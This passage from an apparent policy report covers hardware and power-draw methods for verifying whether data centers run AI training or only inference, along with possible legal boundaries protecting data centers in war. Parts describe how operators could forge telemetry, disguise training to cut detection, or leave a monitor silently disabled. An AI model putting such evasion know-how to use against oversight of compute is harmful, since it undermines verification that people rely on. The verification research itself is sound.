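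In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp looked for these steps in the current flowing into one Nvidia H200. They clamped a probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the optimizer update, when the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory.

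Readings built into the chips can also help distinguish training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine of these readings, including power, temperature and memory use, collected once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, with up to eight chips working together. Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly labeled 3.06 percent of the other work as training. On a type of chip it had not learned from, it still identified at least 99.4 percent of ordinary workloads correctly.

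These readings do not expose a company's data or model weights, but they come from software the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari's result holds only if the operator cannot forge the readings, and preventing forgery would require secure hardware that does not yet exist. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to stay on site.

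A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange corrections, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at random and the mix of work changes constantly.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether software could detect the rhythm of a training run in a data center's power use. The rhythm of a real run drifts, so a search for one fixed frequency would lose track of it. They instead adapted a method that physicists use to search for gravitational waves. In their simulations, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each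 averaged over no more than half a second.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an honest center would set off about three false alarms a day at that rate. Combining the results over a full day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Other regular activity, such as a large batch of similar requests or a chip's own power management, could still cause false alarms in practice.

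An operator may try to disguise its work. In the hardest case, disguise cut Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate to 43 percent, but the simulated building meter still detected at least 87 percent of disguised runs within a day.

### A detector that knows only the permitted work

Most of these detectors learn from examples of both training and inference. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) learns only from recordings of permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else. This suits a protected inference center because the operator would declare what it does, and inspectors would not have to anticipate every form that training might take.

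The experiment used a current probe on the power supply of one H200, taking about 200,000 readings a second. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. All the AI work used the same small language model, with 168 million parameters. The permitted workloads were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, some of it hidden among permitted inference. Kimpson also recorded non-AI computing.

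The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored how much each one differed from the permitted work. Kimpson used separate recordings of text generation and idling to set the alarm threshold, so that 5 percent of those windows exceeded it. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training windows. On the test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of the text-generation windows and 0.1 percent of the idle ones.

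Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm only if it flagged three out of five successive windows. It caught all 188 training bursts that counted toward the result, with a median delay of three seconds. The bursts lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The chip was idle for almost all of the hours behind that last figure and generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip was generating text, but so short a test is statistically compatible with as many as 6.3 false alarms an hour.

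The detector also depends heavily on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the detector flagged every window of prompt reading as suspicious. When the recordings came from a few minutes of a single run, it flagged 29 percent of the text generation on other days. A center that serves many models and updates them often would need a much larger set of recordings, and Kimpson did not test how quickly the work of making them would grow.

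One error in the reference was harder to notice. The software had learned only from text generation, but Kimpson also used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold. Idling differed so much from text generation that it raised the threshold until the monitor missed all 188 bursts of training. The monitor also raised no false alarms, so there was no sign that it had stopped working. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the reference recordings and sometimes run known training on the chips to check that the alarm still went off.

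An alarm from this detector means only that the work is undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during non-AI computing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not prove a violation.

### Why computation is harder to account for than uranium

IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container. If the seal is intact when they return, the same material should be inside. Inspectors can also count chips and seal a server, but the chips look the same after a month of training as after a month of inference. If monitoring fails for that month, nobody can later measure what the chips did. Training produces a file of weights, but the operator can copy it elsewhere.

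Total energy use is the nearest thing that computation has to weight, since every operation consumes some. The relationship is:

Power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter measures only power, and the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. If a computation used 100 units of energy and each operation could have used either one unit or two, the chip could have performed anywhere from 50 to 100 operations.

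*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, an inspector using the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because chips work faster in some formats than in others. Much more information, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, reduced the figure to 0.059.

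Even the lower figure, 5.9 percent, would matter at a large site. The 100,000-chip center in the earlier example could in theory do 8.6 × 10^24 operations a day. If 5.9 percent of that went unexplained, the hidden work could pass 10^26 operations in about six and a half months. Energy totals are therefore a weak check on the amount of computation. The pattern of power use over time is a better sign of what kind of work the chips are doing.

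### Re-running samples

Logs can supply some of the evidence that computation itself does not leave. An operator could record each job in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Inspectors would rerun random samples on a cluster that both sides trust and compare the results. For a training run, they could start from one saved version of the weights and check whether the recorded data and settings produce the next. For inference, they could give the same request to the same model. The answers may differ slightly even if the operator is honest, so inspectors also need a way to control that variation.

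Inspectors can detect widespread false entries by checking a fairly small sample. Suppose 1 percent of the entries in a job log are false. If inspectors re-run 300 jobs chosen at random, and re-running a job reliably reveals whether its entry is false, they have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false entry.

However, re-running a job checks only what the operator wrote down. To look for missing entries, inspectors have to add up the verified jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have done, which is called compute accounting. This is imprecise because efficient software sometimes repeats calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a training run needs 10^25 operations but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors have to decide whether such a gap is normal or whether the chips were doing something else.

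The trusted cluster is also a problem because it would hold copies of both countries' models and code, and each government would have to believe that the other could not steal them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that building such a cluster would take one to six years.

### What a small false-alarm rate would mean

A detector can be right 99 percent of the time and still be wrong about most of the sites it flags. Suppose a norm protects 1,000 inference centers, five of which are secretly training, and a monthly test catches 95 percent of the centers that train and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Each month, the test would flag about five centers that are training and ten that are not.

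The test would flag about five of the centers that train (0.95 × 5 = 4.75) and about ten honest ones (0.01 × 995 = 9.95). The chance that a flagged center is really training is:

4.75 / (4.75 + 9.95) ≈ 32 percent

Two out of three findings would therefore be false. If the test's errors were independent from month to month, each honest center would have an 11 percent chance of at least one false finding in a year. If one finding ended a center's protection, a government looking for a reason to attack would soon have false findings to cite against honest centers.

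A second test would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, there would be about a 98 percent probability that a center that failed both was training. But two power sensors might make the same mistake, for instance if the operator had just installed a new model that uses power differently. An alarm from a power meter should therefore prompt a different kind of check, such as a code review or re-running samples, before anyone treats it as a finding.

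### From one chip to a rival's data center

The results so far are good evidence that training has a physical signature, but much weaker evidence that inspectors could certify a center with 100,000 chips. If each chip had its own monitor and each monitor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's experiment, the center would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would need software that detects when many chips behave suspiciously together.

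A large training run may be easier to see at the building level, since the chips' rises and falls in power add up. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to test this with an external meter on real hardware, but they do not yet have the equipment. They took their model of training from earlier work based on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of inference and have not checked it against a real data center. The next useful experiment would be to put an external meter on a working cluster with thousands of chips, ideally one that serves real customers.

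The inspectors would also face a much stronger opponent than the researchers did. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, and they want the measures to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. No experiment described here showed protection that strong, and none used sensors that two rival governments had agreed to trust.

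Some permitted work would cause disputes even if the sensors were perfect. Cloud companies often adjust a model for a customer by training it briefly on the customer's own data. A detector would correctly identify this as training, and the parties would then have to establish how large the run was and whether their rule allowed it.

Power draw also cannot show what inference is for, so an inspector could not use it to detect AI agents working on the next model. The inspector would need records of who was using the model and what they asked it to do, and customers expect the company to keep those records private.

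## What other boundary could a rule for AI facilities use?

A rule that separates training from inference depends on activity that outsiders can barely see. Drafters could instead use a declared list, or sort data centers by inspection record, size, customer, the harm an attack would do to civilians, or location. Several of these criteria are easier to observe, but those mostly have little to do with what rivals fear. Only separating military from civilian customers has clear support among people who write about data centers. The other criteria are largely extrapolations from nuclear rules or from AI proposals written for different purposes. Under any of them, a site the rule doesn't cover should keep its ordinary protection under the law of war.

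### A declared list

Two governments could exchange the coordinates of data centers that neither may attack, as India and Pakistan do for nuclear sites. No published proposal appears to apply this method to data centers, so the details here are extrapolation.

The owner would decide which sites are protected, and the other side could check that a building stands at the coordinates. Listing a large site would give away little, because data centers are costly to conceal, as Brookings notes. The owner would reveal more by showing which sites its civilians need. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) finds it plausible that rivals will target clusters of data centers, some for economic reasons, much as Cold War target lists covered airfields and missile silos. Iran's Tasnim news agency has already published such a list. After the strikes on Amazon, it named about 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia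 and other companies as "enemy technology infrastructure", according to SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights organization. If an agreement to spare listed sites collapsed, each side could use the other's list to choose targets.

The most obvious way for a country to abuse the list is to put a frontier campus on it. India and Pakistan accept the nuclear equivalent, but a government that wants to keep threatening frontier training would not. A cap on entries might help. If each country could list only 50 sites, it would have to choose between a frontier campus and another cloud center that serves its hospitals. Lists of data centers would also go out of date faster than lists of reactors, because a cloud company can move a hospital's records to an unlisted building overnight.

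### Protection earned by inspection

Under a second approach, a site would gain protection by passing inspections and lose it if the owner refused them. An inspectorate would decide which sites qualified, and an adversary would need to check only whether a site had a current certificate.

Two AI proposals come close to using verification as the boundary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states build security features into many of their AI chips and use them to prove that they are following agreed norms. If a state stopped providing proof, the others would retaliate, probably by no longer complying themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty under which the United States and China would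 lead a coalition to restrict AI training. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Neither proposal promises that a site which passes inspection will be safe from attack. Adding that promise is an extrapolation, and it resembles a 1980s suggestion, which nobody pursued, to protect only nuclear sites under safeguards.

Both owners and attackers could abuse a rule that protects a site only while inspectors are present. An owner could admit inspectors for years, then shut them out on the day it began a forbidden training run. An attacker could bomb the road to the site, wait for the inspectors to leave, and announce that protection had lapsed. Drafters could end protection soon after an owner's refusal but extend it for, say, 90 days if inspectors left because of danger. Somebody would still have to decide why the inspectors were gone, and Iran and Western governments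 still disagree about whether refusal or danger is keeping them out of Iran's bombed enrichment plants.

### Size and network design

Size is much easier to observe than workload, since satellite images show large buildings and their power lines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. That threshold is for deciding which sites need monitoring. It would be far too low for a rule on attacks, because almost every AI data center exceeds it and would be left exposed.

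Suppose instead that a rule protected sites with up to 10 megawatts of AI chips and cooling. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, that allows 6,250 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier for a 100,000-chip center, such a site would take about 15 months to perform 10^26 operations. But a developer that could train efficiently across 16 of these sites would need about a month, and every site would still be within the limit.

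A limit on total electricity would also exclude some of the sites civilians need most, such as Yandex's center at Kaluga, with its reported 63 megawatts. One remedy is to put AI chips and ordinary servers in separate buildings and apply the limit only to the AI buildings. Scher and Thiergart propose this separation for a different reason. Inspectors cannot learn much from a building's power draw if power-hungry non-AI work also runs inside. They think states could introduce the separation within one to two years.

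Sweden's 1980s proposal also sorted nuclear sites by size, but it set a minimum size, while an AI rule would set a maximum. Drafters could also limit the speed of the links between chips, though only inspectors inside the building could check the cables.

### Military and civilian customers

Separating data centers by customer, military or civilian, has the most support. SMEX argues that data centers should not be lawful targets, and calls for "a clear firewall between military and civilian uses" to keep them from becoming targets. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) wants armed forces to keep their data and AI models apart from civilian cloud systems as far as feasible. Both ask more of governments and companies than existing law does, but the boundary itself follows the law closely, because a center with no present or planned military use is already a civilian object.

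Governments and cloud companies would draw this line through their contracts, and an adversary could observe almost nothing. Cloud software moves work between sites according to demand, and Buzatu points out that an outsider cannot tell which data or algorithms a particular building is processing at a given moment. An army could exploit this by renting servers through a contractor. An attacker could also claim that a site had a hidden military tenant, and the company would struggle to disprove this without exposing its customers' records.

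Even an honest company may be unable to separate its military customers from the rest. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), written by four lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, advises cloud companies to label military workloads or route them through separate infrastructure. The lawyers acknowledge that many companies cannot currently do this. When an army buys a standard commercial service, its work may run on the same machines as everyone else's, and only the user account distinguishes it.

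The nearest nuclear model is the IAEA's phrase "devoted to peaceful purposes". It has the same weakness, since outsiders must take the owner's word or demand an inspection. A boundary based on a facility's customers also doesn't address the fear behind MAIM, because a company could build superintelligence without any military contracts.

### The defender's duty to separate

Part of this separation is already a legal duty. Under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, warring states must try, as far as feasible, to keep civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, and to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. States outside the protocol still have a customary duty to take feasible precautions. McKenzie and Massingham apply Article 58 to digital infrastructure and argue that its designers must take the duty into account. The design stage matters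 because nobody can move a data center once an attack is underway. In *Data Centers at War*, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) warn that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in war.

Just Security's March analysis of the Amazon strikes, by the same two lawyers, sets out the options. Civilians are safest if the army stays out of shared data centers. South Korea built a separate center for its defense documents and plans, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. An army that needs a commercial provider can ask for separate buildings, and Amazon makes self-contained data centers for the Pentagon that can be deployed independently. If that is impossible, the army can at least keep its data out of buildings that hold hospital or banking data.

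"Feasible" leaves states a lot of room, because they may take military success into account. Israel argues that large technology companies give it computing power and storage it could not get from state-owned centers alone. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty ever requires full physical separation, and which party should act: the company, the host state or the state that benefits from the center. Buzatu proposes settling such questions through a process like the one that produced the 2008 Montreux Document, in which governments restated how the law applies to private military companies.

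An army also has a selfish reason not to separate military and civilian work, since a dedicated military center is easier for the enemy to identify and attack. Under Article 51(8) of the protocol, an attacker must take precautions and weigh civilian harm even if the defender has mixed the two.

Arms-control researchers Scher and Thiergart make a similar recommendation for a different reason. They would keep AI data centers off sensitive military sites because a government will not admit foreign inspectors who might see military secrets on the way in.

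### Civilian harm

Article 56 protects nuclear power stations because an attack could release radiation. A comparable AI rule would protect data centers whose loss would endanger lives, such as those that hold patient records or route emergency calls.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants data centers included in strong international rules protecting civilian infrastructure, according to Briefly's *Microsoft hints at bit bunkers for war zones*. Mayhew suggests that states at a nuclear security conference could pledge not to attack one another's critical infrastructure and define exactly which facilities the pledge covers. A test that ranks data centers by expected harm would be an extrapolation from Article 56.

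The host government would probably name the vital services, and the provider would identify the buildings that run them. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicize the civilian role of their sites and the harm an attack would cause, because attackers have a legal duty to consider that harm. An adversary could verify some of these claims, since hospitals and banks often say publicly which cloud they use, but owners would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

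A test of actual harm would also penalize good preparation. A hospital with a complete backup can resume work elsewhere, as most Amazon customers could after Iran's strikes, so its data center would get less protection than one whose customers lacked complete backups. Drafters could avoid this by protecting every center that runs certain services, such as patient records, whether or not a backup exists.

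### Territory

A rule could protect AI data centers by location, since anyone with a map can check whether one lies inside a protected zone. The African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty uses a geographic boundary, and a similar rule for AI could cover data centers in countries that stay out of a war. UNIDIR warns that an army's cloud computing may be spread across neutral states, which could tempt its enemy to strike far from the fighting.

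If a similar rule were extrapolated to the Gulf, other states would promise not to attack data centers there, and the Gulf states would host neither military computing nor frontier training. African states could make a blanket promise because they had given up nuclear weapons. The Emirates would have to give up more than the African states did. They first planned a ten-square-mile Stargate UAE campus, though the project is reportedly under review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

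The United States and China have less need for a zone because most of their data centers will be on their own soil. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that this will protect them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". That protection comes from the danger of attacking a great power's homeland, so it would be weakest in the crisis that MAIM is meant to address.

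A territorial rule could also distinguish towns from remote land. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that states could show that their retaliatory strikes would hit only data centers and not population centers. The MAIM proposal favors putting large data centers in remote places for a similar reason, although its expert version, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), observes that rivals could easily see a desert compound by satellite and attack it preemptively. A rule that protected only sites in towns would give developers a reason to build frontier clusters among people's homes, which Article 58 is meant to prevent.

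### Marking and sheltering

States could mark the protected sites, whichever boundary they chose. Additional Protocol I encourages them to mark nuclear power stations, dams and dykes with three bright orange circles in a row, to prevent accidental attacks. A data center could have a similar sign on its roof, though nobody appears to have proposed one.

The ICRC is developing a Digital Emblem, a machine-readable marker that would identify the computer systems of hospitals and certain humanitarian organizations. Hickey and colleagues report that an internet standards body set up a working group on it in July 2025 and that a prototype was announced a year later. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* supports the project but stresses that the emblem creates no new legal protection.

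The emblem would protect servers better from hackers than from drones. Suppose a hospital's records sit on 200 marked servers in a building with 20,000 others. An intruder inside the network could recognize those servers and leave them alone, but a missile would destroy them with the rest. The emblem could therefore help limit the early, digital steps of sabotage under MAIM, but it would offer little protection in an attack like Iran's on Amazon.

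Any effective protection also gives owners a reason to use it to shield valuable work. A developer could store one hospital's records on its frontier campus and claim that the whole campus was off limits to attack. The law of war already deals with this problem at hospitals. Under Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, a civilian hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it to harm the enemy, but only after a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to stop.

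A rule for data centers could copy this. The accusing state would name the site and the suspected work, and the owner would have perhaps 14 days to admit inspectors. Two weeks is about half the time that 100,000 chips need to perform 10^26 operations, so the warning would often come early enough to matter for a large training run. The warning would be much less useful against AI agents doing research, because the owner could move them to another protected site the same day.

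### Three sites compared

Three hypothetical sites in the same country have no military customers. The first, a cloud center in a city, runs ordinary servers for hospitals and banks. The second, on the edge of the city, has 40 megawatts of AI chips that process requests from hospitals and businesses by day and train a new model at night. The third is a 500-megawatt frontier campus in the desert.

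| Boundary | City cloud | Mixed center | Frontier campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared list | Protected if listed | Protected if listed | Protected if listed |
| Inspection, inference only | Protected | Exposed, because it trains | Exposed |
| Size, up to 10 MW of AI chips | Protected | Exposed | Exposed |
| No military customers | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Civilian harm | Protected | Protected if hospitals depend on it | Exposed |
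| Territory: countries in a zone | Protected only in the zone | Protected only in the zone | Protected only in the zone |
| Territory: populated areas | Protected | Protected | Exposed |

Every method would protect the city cloud, as long as its owner lists it or its country joins the zone. The methods differ most on the mixed center. Rules based on inspection or size would leave it unprotected because a rival has reason to fear it, while a test of civilian harm would protect it because patients need it. The operator could resolve the conflict by moving the night training elsewhere, but it would then have to leave its chips idle or find other work for them.

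The customer line gives the oddest results. It protects the frontier campus because the developer sells nothing to an army. If an army rented a few servers in the city cloud to plan operations, the hospitals' data center would lose its protection under this line, while the campus would still be protected.

### Could any line hold?

A skeptic can argue that all these boundaries fail because an enemy can see where a data center is and roughly how large it is, but not what the chips are doing, which is what it fears. A government that believes its rival is weeks from a decisive advantage will not hold back because of a map or a certificate. Between countries already at war, even a boundary that everyone can see may fail within hours.

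In one example, President Trump announced on 14 September 2026 that Russia and Ukraine had agreed not to hit energy targets. Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine would stop if its partners ensured that Russia spared Ukraine's energy facilities, critical infrastructure and food supply routes, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says ready to halt strikes on energy targets* (2026). The Kremlin welcomed Trump's call on Ukraine to stop, but nothing came of the proposal. Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" again on 11 October. A power plant in Kharkiv came under attack that evening, according to Blann, Morton and Binkley's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an 'energy ceasefire'* (2026). An energy ceasefire would not have covered Yandex's data center in Vladimir, which Ukrainian drones hit the same day.

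The boundary was easy to identify, since nobody needs an inspector to recognize a power plant. But Moscow had not publicly confirmed the October ceasefire when the Kharkiv plant was hit. The episode is good evidence that a third party cannot create restraint by announcing it, and weaker evidence about whether a boundary would hold if both sides had accepted it.

An imperfect boundary can still restrain two states if both would lose by crossing it. India and Pakistan kept exchanging unverified lists of their nuclear sites even after fighting each other in 2025, and each has sites that the other could hit in return. Similarly, most countries that could attack a rival's data centers also depend on their own.

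The prospect of retaliation is enough to deter an attack when the expected future loss exceeds the immediate gain. Suppose a government would gain 10 units once by destroying its rival's protected centers, then lose 4 units in every later month as the two sides attacked each other's centers. If there is an 80 percent chance each month that the contest continues, the expected future loss is 4 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8), or 16 units, so the government does better by not attacking. If the chance is only 50 percent, the expected loss falls to 4 units, and the government does better by attacking.

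Restraint is therefore weakest when a government thinks the contest is about to end, as it might if its rival were close to superintelligence. But the gain from the attack matters just as much. If destroying a cloud center that serves hospitals would bring only 2 units, the government should leave it alone even at 50 percent. A rough line around such centers could hold in a crisis even if no line around a frontier campus would.
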